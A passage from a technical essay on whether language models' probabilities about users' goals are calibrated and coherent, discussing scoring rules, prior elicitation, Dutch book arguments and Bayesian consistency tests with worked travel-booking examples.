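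The Brier score needs no bins. If the true frequency is $q$ and the assistant assigns probability $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$, so exaggeration does not improve it. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more. After four cheap bookings, the money-saving goal has a probability of 0.988. If the traveller actually wanted to save time, the logarithmic penalty is 4.4, and it would be infinite if the assistant had assigned the money-saving goal 100%, whereas the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1.

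A coherent assistant can still be badly calibrated, as the earlier example of a correct update from a mistaken prior showed.

### Which people, which goal and what record

Whether probabilities over goals are calibrated depends on the population in which the goals are counted. Suppose two-thirds of an assistant's users are students, 90% of whom want to save money, and the rest are business travellers, 30% of whom do. An assistant that assigns a 70% probability to this goal for every user is calibrated over all its users, but its probability is 20 percentage points too low for students and 40 too high for business travellers. Telling a language model which group a user belongs to should help, provided the model has learned how the groups differ.

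Survey data suggest that language models' probabilities often do not match real frequencies. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, prompted models to answer as members of up to 687 demographic groups and compared the answers with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They tested 164 combinations of model version, question and readout. The median accuracy was about 0.83, where 1 means that every group's distribution of answers matches the survey. But the median score for structure, a rank correlation measuring whether the same pairs of groups differ in the model as in the survey, was about 0.06. Fine-tuning models on Mexican survey answers brought their average for Mexico closer to the real one but did not make the differences among Mexicans more accurate. The study covers attitudes rather than goals, but a prior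 over goals that changes with the user's description could fail in the same way.

The frequency of a goal also depends on how specifically it is described. More travellers want "a cheap flight" than want "the cheapest flight without an overnight stop". Using a list of more specific goals can improve the Brier score of an assistant that has no information about the person's goal. With twenty mutually exclusive goals, an assistant that gives each one a probability of 0.05 gets an average Brier score of 0.0475 per goal, because 0.05 is nearly right for the nineteen goals the person does not have. Scores are comparable only between assistants that use the same list.

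Someone then has to find out what the person's goal was. Bookings are easy to collect, but they record choices rather than goals. If 70% of travellers want to save money, and people choose with the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 from the earlier example, only 60% will book the cheap flight. An assistant that correctly says 70% will look overconfident by 10 points when compared with the bookings. Asking people is more direct, but someone like the cake shopper described earlier, who settled some details only when asked, had no earlier goal to report. Simulated users avoid this problem because the experimenter sets their goals, as Qiu and colleagues did with their flight buyers, but the experimenter then also determines how often each goal occurs.

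### Priors about people and everyday quantities

Researchers can recover a model's prior without asking the model to state it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If it answered 78, for example, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again about a man of that age. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

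Each round draws a hypothesis $h$ (the lifespan) from the posterior $P(h \mid d)$ and then new data $d$ (the age) from the likelihood $P(d \mid h)$. If $h$ already follows the prior, drawing $d$ from the likelihood gives a pair from the joint distribution. Redrawing $h$ from the posterior leaves that joint distribution unchanged, so the new $h$ also follows the prior. The chain therefore converges to the prior from any starting point.

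The most common values in the recovered priors for lifespans, film earnings, the length of poems, pharaohs' reigns, film running times and baking times matched those that earlier experiments had recovered from people. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye, because the human results existed only as published graphs. In a separate task about causes, they checked whether the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other judgements better than a uniform prior did. It was slightly more accurate when the cause promoted an effect, with a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21, and slightly less accurate when the cause prevented one, with 0.27 against 0.26.

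A model can also resemble people without being well calibrated. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4 did better because its estimates differed from theirs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked for the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 93%, GPT-4o 87% and people 78%. The human average does not show which is best calibrated, because that depends on how many pilots are men. The models' answers also varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for Claude and 15 for people, so repeated sampling would not reproduce human disagreement.

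The method assumes that the model samples from its posterior. A model that always gave the single most probable lifespan might say 78 for every man younger than that, and the chain would show a spike even if the underlying prior were broad. The coin-flip result is even more doubtful. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred, and the chains drifted towards "almost always heads" or "almost never heads". Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a U-shaped prior like the human one. But a program that had no prior belief about coins and just repeated the observed proportion would drift the same way, because a chain stops changing once it reaches ten heads or ten tails. More than half of the program's chains would be stuck at 0 or 1 after twelve rounds. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines this kind of task to separate models that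 sample from models that answer deterministically. Other coin-flip experiments, which read token probabilities directly, also found biased priors.

Zhu and Griffiths could draw ages from a uniform distribution, but a chain over goals would need a likelihood for what people say or choose given their goals. If that likelihood differed from the one implicit in the model's answers, the chain would converge to a distribution other than the model's prior.

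*OpenEstimate* (2025) compares language models' priors with estimates from real samples of different sizes. Priors from OpenAI's o4-mini beat an estimate based on five observations in about 40% to 70% of cases, but their advantage shrank quickly as the samples grew. If models' priors over goals are no better, a developer who learned the true goals of a few dozen users would have a better prior than the model's.

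### Before and after post-training

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes this history and one proposed cause of the decline, that the reward models used in post-training give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are right.

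Pretraining minimizes the logarithmic score on the next token, so it rewards calibrated predictions of text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither pretraining nor training on human preferences requires the stated probability of an answer to match how often it is right. Rewarding correct answers can even make token probabilities less calibrated. If 70% of travellers want to save money and the rest want to save time, a model that answers "save money" 70% of the time and "save time" otherwise is right in 58% of cases ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always answers "save money" is right in 70%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this argument in general form and concludes that it should not be surprising when the token probabilities of post-trained models are a poor guide to confidence.

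Post-training can also make a model's probabilities depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base model was already well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat model's answers varied more with the phrasing. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a model's base version to try to restore the calibration lost in post-training.

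### Current models

The best recent models state fairly good probabilities on questions with known answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

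The volunteer and the best models tied on Brier score, which also rewards knowing more answers, but the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every question. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. The volunteer's actual score was about 0.10 better than this constant-confidence score, while Gemini's was 0.04 better than its own. These results come from one person, who had a minute per question and internet access, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

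Calibration also varies with the task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* measured verbalized confidence on three sets of tasks. ECE ranged from 0.025 to 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.076 to 0.222 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 0.087 to 0.316 for Qwen3.5 397B. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Token probabilities are sometimes better calibrated than verbalized confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that verbalized confidence had a higher ECE than token probabilities in every model it audited, by 0.286 to 0.582. In Kim and Kang's experiments on smaller open models, the average ECE was 0.433 for verbalized confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities, whether they read the token probabilities after the bare question or after the prompt that had produced the answer. However, the token probabilities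 were too low in 18 of 20 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

Developers can correct much of this miscalibration if they know the actual outcomes. *BAS* (2026) fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on one set of factual questions. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from between 60% and 90% to low single digits, and most of the gain came from relatively few examples. The correction works only to the extent that those examples represent the cases the model is later used on.

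### When nobody records the outcome

Event forecasting provides many outcomes against which to check probabilities, since each question has written criteria and a date on which everyone learns the answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers the main open question to be how far this success extends to less conventional kinds of question. Goal inference is one such kind. If an assistant guesses a traveller's goal, books a flight and hears no complaint, it has learned almost nothing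 about whether the guess was right.

Some errors in a model's probabilities are detectable without a record of outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 everyday scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. The true frequencies must sum to 100%, so a model whose answers sum to 110% is wrong by at least 5 points on one of them. On average, the answers of 14 models summed to more than 100%, by between 4.2 and 16.6 points, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 summed to less, by 5.1 and 7.7 points respectively. A model can pass this test without being calibrated, because answers of 70% and 30% sum to 100% whatever the true frequencies are.

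Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below 100% pessimism. But swapping the two answers leaves the sum unchanged, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. Their opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would count as pessimistic. It is safer to conclude that most of the models overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about. An assistant that asks only "How likely is it that this traveller wants to save money?" may get an inflated answer for that reason alone.

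Post-training lowered the sum in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, although two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. When the scenario stated the relevant frequency, every model repeated it and the error disappeared. A developer who has measured how common a goal is can therefore put the figure in the prompt instead of relying on the model's own estimate.

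Disagreement between models is another warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require a record of how often each goal occurs. When two models give clearly different distributions for the same traveller, at most one can match the true frequencies. Huang and colleagues found such disagreement for destinations, restaurants and products.

To learn which one does, a developer has to find out some users' actual goals, for instance by interviewing a random sample after they travel. For travellers to whom the assistant gives a probability of 0.7, the developer could estimate the true frequency with a standard error of 5 percentage points from about 84 interviews. Checking another probability level or group of users separately would take about as many more interviews.

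## Whether probabilities given at one moment are consistent with each other

Cho and Koshiyama tested one rule of coherence by asking for the probabilities of both success and failure. A developer can test the other rules by asking a model several logically related questions about one traveller and comparing the answers. The evidence about the traveller stays fixed, so these comparisons don't test whether probabilities change correctly when new evidence arrives.

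### What the axioms require of goals

Under the axioms of probability, if the goals on a list exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must sum to 1. A model breaks this rule if it gives 0.6 to "mainly wants to save money" and 0.5 to "mainly wants to save time" for a traveller who must have one of these goals. Without "mainly", the two probabilities could properly add up to more than 1, because a traveller can want both a low fare and a short trip.

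A narrower goal can never be more probable than a broader goal that contains it. A model that gives 0.7 to "wants a cheap flight" and 0.8 to "wants a cheap flight without an overnight stop" breaks this rule, since everyone with the second goal also has the first.

A model must also give the same probability to two wordings of the same goal. If it gives 0.7 to a traveller "wants the lowest fare" and 0.6 to the same traveller "wants the cheapest ticket", it is assigning probabilities to phrases rather than to what the traveller wants.

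### The Dutch book argument

The traditional argument against incoherent probabilities is that an agent who holds them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Its first premise is that a probability is a fair price. An agent that gives a goal probability $q$ should be willing to buy or sell, for $q$, a ticket that pays 1 if the person has that goal and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives 0.6 to saving money and 0.5 to saving time, it will pay 0.60 for the first ticket and 0.50 for the second.

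The second premise is that bets that are fair individually are also fair together, so the agent buys both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the traveller wants. The third premise is a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that a set of bets guaranteeing a loss exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. The fourth premise is that a rational agent would not accept a guaranteed loss. It follows that a rational agent's probabilities are coherent.

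Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, write the agent's total payoff as

$$\Pi(\theta) = \sum_j s_j\,\big(1_{\{\theta \in H_j\}} - q_j\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the person's actual goal, $q_j$ is the probability of hypothesis $H_j$, and the indicator is 1 if $H_j$ is true and 0 otherwise. The stake $s_j$ is positive when the agent buys and negative when it sells. For the two wordings above, the agent buys at 0.7 and sells at 0.6. The payouts cancel and it is down 0.10. For the overnight stop, it buys the narrower ticket at 0.8 and sells the broader one at 0.7. It loses 0.10 if the payouts cancel and 1.10 if the traveller wants a cheap flight but doesn't mind stopping overnight.

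*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how incoherent a model is by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake. In the first example, the bettor makes 0.10 on two tickets, or 0.05 per unit. This equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, since moving each by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

The main objection is that a language model does not bet. It has no money to lose, and a number it writes may be just text rather than the price of a bet. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions findings that bettors can exploit language models directly. The objection gives some reason not to call the model irrational, but much less reason to trust a system that acts on the model's numbers.

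Suppose a planning program maximizes expected utility for a traveller who wants either to save money or to save time. It can reserve a cheap seat for €57, a fast seat for €48, or both. The cheap seat is worth €100 if the traveller wants to save money, the fast seat is worth €100 if the traveller wants to save time, and each is otherwise worth nothing. If these goals are assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the expected gains are 0.6 × 100 − 57 = €3 and 0.5 × 100 − 48 = €2, so the program reserves both seats. It spends €105 on two seats, only one of which will be worth €100, so it is certain to lose €5. Coherent probabilities could not justify both purchases, because they would have to exceed 0.57 and 0.48, which already sum to 1.05.

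The program loses this money only because it evaluates the two reservations separately. If it calculated the result of buying both under each goal, it would find a €5 loss either way and decline. But then whether it bought the same two reservations would depend on whether its designer had set it to evaluate them separately or together.

Another argument for coherence doesn't depend on bets or purchases. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever turns out to be true. For example, probabilities of 0.6 that the traveller wants to save money and 0.5 that the traveller wants to save time would become 0.55 and 0.45. The total squared error then falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the traveller wants to save money, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the traveller wants to save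 time.

### Tests with separate questions

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. The models gave separate probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and similar combinations. Zhu and Griffiths then combined these into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs came out close to zero. Sums with more plus signs than minus signs came out positive, as they do when people answer.

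An answer pulled part of the way towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. In the model of human judgement that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person draws a few mental samples and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. For an underlying probability $\theta$, the average answer is then

$$(1-2b)\,\theta + b$$

where $b$ is larger when the samples are few or the prior is strong. Each plus sign adds a $b$ and each minus sign removes one. For two exclusive and exhaustive goals, the distortions cancel and the answers still sum to 1. For $K$ goals they sum to $1 + (K-2)b$, so with $b = 0.1$ three goals sum to 1.1 and ten goals to 1.8. A developer who tests only pairs of opposites would miss this error.

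Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5, as people's answers do. The explanation for this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself, because a rival theory that adds random noise to the samples fits the results about as well. Larger models gave more coherent probabilities, but none was fully coherent.

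Recent models rarely make the most famous mistake of this kind, which is to rate "A and B" as more probable than A. Cho and Koshiyama found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made it on none of the English test items, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 5% and Mistral Large on 10%.

The law of total probability is harder to satisfy, because it links several answers that a model has to work out from evidence. For an event $X$ and a set of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses $z$, it says that

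$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In the earlier example, where 70% of travellers want to save money, the right-hand side equals 0.6, the share who book the cheap flight. If a model gives the same probabilities for goals and choices but assigns a probability of 0.8 to a cheap booking, its probabilities are inconsistent.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven frontier models follow the law of total probability. Each problem gave the model records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, from which it had to infer a hidden state, such as whether a source was careful. In separate calls, the model gave the probability of a final event, of each hidden state, and of the event given each state. The hidden state is analogous to a goal in goal inference, although none of the problems concerned what people want.

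The average gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its own probabilities for the parts of the problem ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap amounts to 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the next most coherent, with a gap of 1.9 points. Every model was close to coherent on synthetic problems that stated all the probabilities and required only a calculation. The gaps were widest on problems that linked several claims and described the sources only in words such as "almost always correct", reaching 0.64 in log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. This result is relevant to goal inference because evidence about goals also usually comes in words.

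Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's gaps on a given problem stayed in the same direction, so asking again would not help much. Checking only whether the probabilities of the hidden states summed to 1 would not have revealed these gaps, because the typical deviation from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model.

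Training a model to output probabilities directly seems to make them more consistent, but not fully consistent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies (for instance, one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither). For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of probabilities. Each pair should sum to 1.

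| System | Average distance from 1 | Average signed deviation | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 of 480 |

Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with reasoning switched off. Its two readouts erred in opposite directions on the same questions, so much of the incoherence must come from the readout. The written numbers also appear more coherent than they are, because about 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that uses only those two values passes the test whenever it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

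Jev's errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce, and were larger with three options than with two. Its probabilities for the three labels, each from a separate question, summed to 1.14 on average. Setting $b = 0.14$ in the formula above gives that total. It also gives Jev's average answer to "is it either of the other two labels?", which was 0.62 instead of 0.67. But Jev's average for "is it not this label?" was almost exactly right, so a pull towards 0.5 can't fully explain Jev's answers.

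Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's return the next day, with each question in its own session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee from a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.002 per unit of stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding details unrelated to returns to the prompt could raise a model's incoherence tenfold. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

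### Separate conversations and a single dialogue

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answers. They used questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark to write ten scenarios for each of three consistency requirements. Each scenario was a question and its negation, a series of six increasingly strict thresholds, or two wordings of one question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered each question once in a fresh conversation and once in a dialogue that contained the previous questions and answers.

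When the probabilities came from separate conversations, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The models can evidently apply the rules when the earlier numbers are in the context.

The figure for separate conversations overstates the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so two answers that varied by a percentage point would fail. A series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and a single reversal made the whole series fail. Some paired wordings also differed in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" were compatible. Other violations were too large for these explanations. Gemini gave a 35% probability to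 a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% to neither happening.

Coherent answers within a dialogue don't show that the probabilities are right, because a model can make its later answers fit its first. Gemini gave a 50% probability to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in another conversation, 55% to someone else winning. If Gemini had started a dialogue with each number and made its second answer fit, one dialogue would give the Democrat 50% and the other 45%. Both dialogues would be coherent, but at least one of these probabilities would be wrong. Combining questions also does not always improve coherence. Jev was no more coherent when Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item into one request.

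### Goldstein's argument that language models cannot be ideally rational

Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this kind of incoherence follows from next-word prediction itself. Goldstein's example can be recast with a traveller who mainly wants to save money, save time or travel in comfort. In it, a model's token probabilities reflect three possible views about the traveller, each coherent.

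| View | Token probability | Save money | Save time | Either of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always writes its most probable answer, it writes 30% for saving money and 40% for saving time, the figures from P1. For "either of the two" it writes 30%, because P2 and P3 both give that figure and are together more probable than P1. Suppose a ticket for each of the three answers pays $100 if that answer is true. Someone betting at the model's probabilities would buy the first two tickets for $70, sell the third for $30 and lose $40 whatever the traveller wanted. If the model samples its answers instead, they may be inconsistent whenever more than one view has some probability.

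A person unsure between the three views would average them, which gives coherent probabilities of 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein argues that picking a likely number to write is different from averaging, and that only averaging guarantees coherence.

That is right, but it doesn't show that a language model must be incoherent. A network could compute the average internally and then put most of its token probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%". Those token probabilities would not need to be close to 1. If P1 had a token probability of 0.6, P1's number would be the most probable answer to every question, and the model would write 30%, 40% and 70%. Goldstein replies that token probabilities will stay spread out because training text contains varied claims about likelihood and training penalizes extreme predictions. This describes a base model better than an assistant, since post-training can concentrate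 token probabilities heavily, as it did for the first words of Gemma's solutions to mathematics problems.

The argument also assumes that answers with the same meaning get the same token probability, so that "yes" to a statement is as probable as "no" to its negation. Goldstein considers this a requirement of rationality. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities are far from meeting it, so the model is incoherent before it has picked any answer, and Goldstein's mechanism isn't needed to explain that incoherence.

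A developer can average many sampled replies outside the model, and in the example the means approach 21%, 25% and 46%. Averaging makes the probabilities of goals consistent with each other, but it doesn't always do so for conditional probabilities. Suppose half of a model's replies give a goal probability 0.8 and give a certain choice probability 0.9 if the person has that goal. The other half give 0.2 and 0.1, and in both cases nobody without the goal makes that choice. The model's direct answers for the probability of the choice then average (0.72 + 0.02)/2 = 0.37, but multiplying the average probability of the goal by the average conditional probability of the choice gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

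Goldstein accepts that the barrier disappears within one continuous conversation, which fits the results of Filbry and colleagues. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining a model's degree of belief by its token probabilities instead of the numbers it writes. Goldstein replies that token probabilities are not beliefs, because they produce text directly and never combine with desires to select an action. In a goal-inference system, however, a planning program can read the token probabilities and combine them with the value of each outcome. Their coherence then matters more than whether they count as the model's beliefs.

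Dragonevskiy gives a more convincing reason to expect contradictions between conversations. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If people who assert the claim wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in the other, a perfect next-word predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 depending on how the question is phrased. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of text. A traveller's style may be evidence of what the traveller wants, but the style of a developer's prompt is not. More data would not remove the effect, though later training could.

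### Scoring each goal in a separate call

An assistant could use a separate call to ask a model about each possible goal, for example "Does this traveller mainly want to save money?" The answers are not a probability distribution, and dividing them by their total makes them sum to 1 but can still leave them wrong. Suppose the right probabilities are 0.8 for saving money and 0.1 for each of two other goals, and the model pulls its answers towards 0.5 with $b = 0.14$. It answers about 0.72, 0.21 and 0.21, which become 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19 after division. If nine other goals share the remaining 0.2 instead of two, the probability of saving money falls to 0.34 after division. A longer list therefore makes the assistant less sure of a goal that the evidence supports just as strongly, so it will ask more needless questions.

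A single multiple-choice question avoids this problem, since the program rescales the labels' probabilities to sum to 1. However, Jev's separate answers, even after Li and colleagues rescaled them to sum to 1, differed from its multiple-choice answers by 0.096 on average. A threshold tuned on one format, such as "book without asking above 0.8", should therefore not carry over to the other. The order effects described earlier still apply to the multiple-choice format.

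GOOD also scores likelihoods one goal at a time. The tenfold effect of irrelevant details suggests that the prompts for these should be identical except for the goal. Filbry and colleagues' results favour storing an assistant's probabilities and putting them in the prompt when it helps the same traveller in a new conversation.

Comparing answers from separate calls is still useful for spotting likely errors. In Potash's test, when a model's direct answer was far from the one calculated from its parts, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two nearly agreed. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that far apart cannot both be close to the truth. An assistant could treat such a gap as a reason to ask the traveller before booking. It should not automatically prefer either answer, since the direct one was usually closer to the truth for Haiku and the calculated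 one for Gemini.

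## Whether a model's prior, likelihood and posterior fit together

Bayes' rule determines how a model's probabilities should change after a piece of evidence, so it provides a further test of coherence. A developer asks the model, in separate calls, for the prior of each goal, the likelihood of some evidence under each goal, and the posterior. The developer then calculates the posterior from the model's prior and likelihoods and compares it with the one the model stated. Because the test only compares the model's answers with one another, it works even if nobody knows what the traveller wants, but a model with a mistaken prior can pass it.

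The calls have to be separate because a model with its earlier numbers in context may just multiply them. *BASIL* (2025) uses the test to study how a user's opinion affects a model's probabilities. It treats those probabilities as observable outputs, without assuming that they correspond to anything inside the model.

### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose a model gives the same numbers as in the flight example, with even prior odds and likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25 for a cheap booking. These imply a posterior of 0.75 for "save money", but the model answers 0.60 when the developer asks for the posterior directly.

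The developer can calculate the model's update exponent, written $\lambda$ here, from this answer:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(\text{posterior odds}) - \ln(\text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})} = \frac{\ln 1.5 - \ln 1}{\ln 3} \approx 0.37$$

because a probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5:1. If the model kept to this exponent, four cheap bookings would take it to about 5:1, a probability of 0.84, instead of 0.988.

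An exponent calculated from one answer can be misleading. With a prior of 0.5 and weak evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the correct posterior is 0.524. A model that writes only multiples of 5% must answer 0.50 or 0.55, and this rounding alone makes its exponent 0 or 2.1. A model that ignores its prior can also appear to over-update. With prior odds of 1:9 and a likelihood ratio of 3, the correct posterior is 0.25. A model that answers 0.75 has used the evidence correctly but ignored the prior, yet the formula gives it an exponent of 3. To tell these errors apart, a developer needs to estimate separately how much weight the model gives to the prior and to the evidence, using many cases in which both vary.

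Another measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which works for any number of goals. With $q$ for the stated posterior and $p$ for the one Bayes' rule gives, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_g q(g) \ln\frac{q(g)}{p(g)} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.75} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.25} \approx 0.054$$

The divergence is measured in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It doesn't show the direction of the error. An answer of 0.88, which overshoots, has nearly the same divergence (0.053) as an answer of 0.60. The update exponent distinguishes the two, since it is 1.8 for the answer of 0.88.

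A test of coherence also needs evidence that allows an incoherent model to fail. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* compared stated posteriors with those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods and found a close match. However, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence a probability of zero under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero. Most of the stated posteriors were 95% or higher, but a model that answered "almost certainly" to everything would have matched just as well. Evidence of moderate strength, such as a single flight booking, makes a stricter test.

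### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) applied the test to token probabilities. One of their examples is close to goal inference. To get a prior, they gave the model a line about a conversation on literary styles, followed by "My favourite author is", and measured the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare". To get a likelihood, they added one of these names and measured the probability that the text continues with "I prefer reading social observers". To get the posterior, they put that sentence first and measured the probabilities of the names again.

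For two candidate answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between the update that the likelihoods call for and the update that the model makes:

$$\text{BCC} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\;\; \ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

All these probabilities also depend on the conversation so far. GPT-4o generated the data, which cover ten categories, such as novelists. Each category has at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Imran and colleagues asked for candidate answers with equal numbers of tokens, which avoids the bias towards short phrases. There were 6,460 comparisons per model.

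The study covered base models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5), the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Coherence rose with size in every family, apart from one reversal between the two largest GPT-2 models. The listed coherence coefficients range from 0.477, for the smallest GPT-2, to 0.743, for the largest Qwen. The correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.906. The study did not cover post-trained models, whose token probabilities can behave quite differently.

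A high coefficient does not show that a model updates by the right amount. A model whose updates are always half as large as they should be, on the log scale, still has a coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation over the average squared difference between expected and observed updates because the squared difference favors uninformative models. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, and so would its error. They suggest that the use of an error-based measure may explain why earlier work found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

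The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones avoids both problems. It is an average update exponent, so a model that halves every update gets 0.5. Imran and colleagues report slopes between 0.295 and 0.482 for the models they list, which suggests that all of them under-update. But random error in the measured likelihood ratios also lowers the fitted slope. If such error accounted for all the scatter, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the correlation. The last column of the table gives this adjusted slope, assuming an ordinary least-squares fit.

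| Model | BCC | Fitted slope | Slope if all scatter is error in the likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
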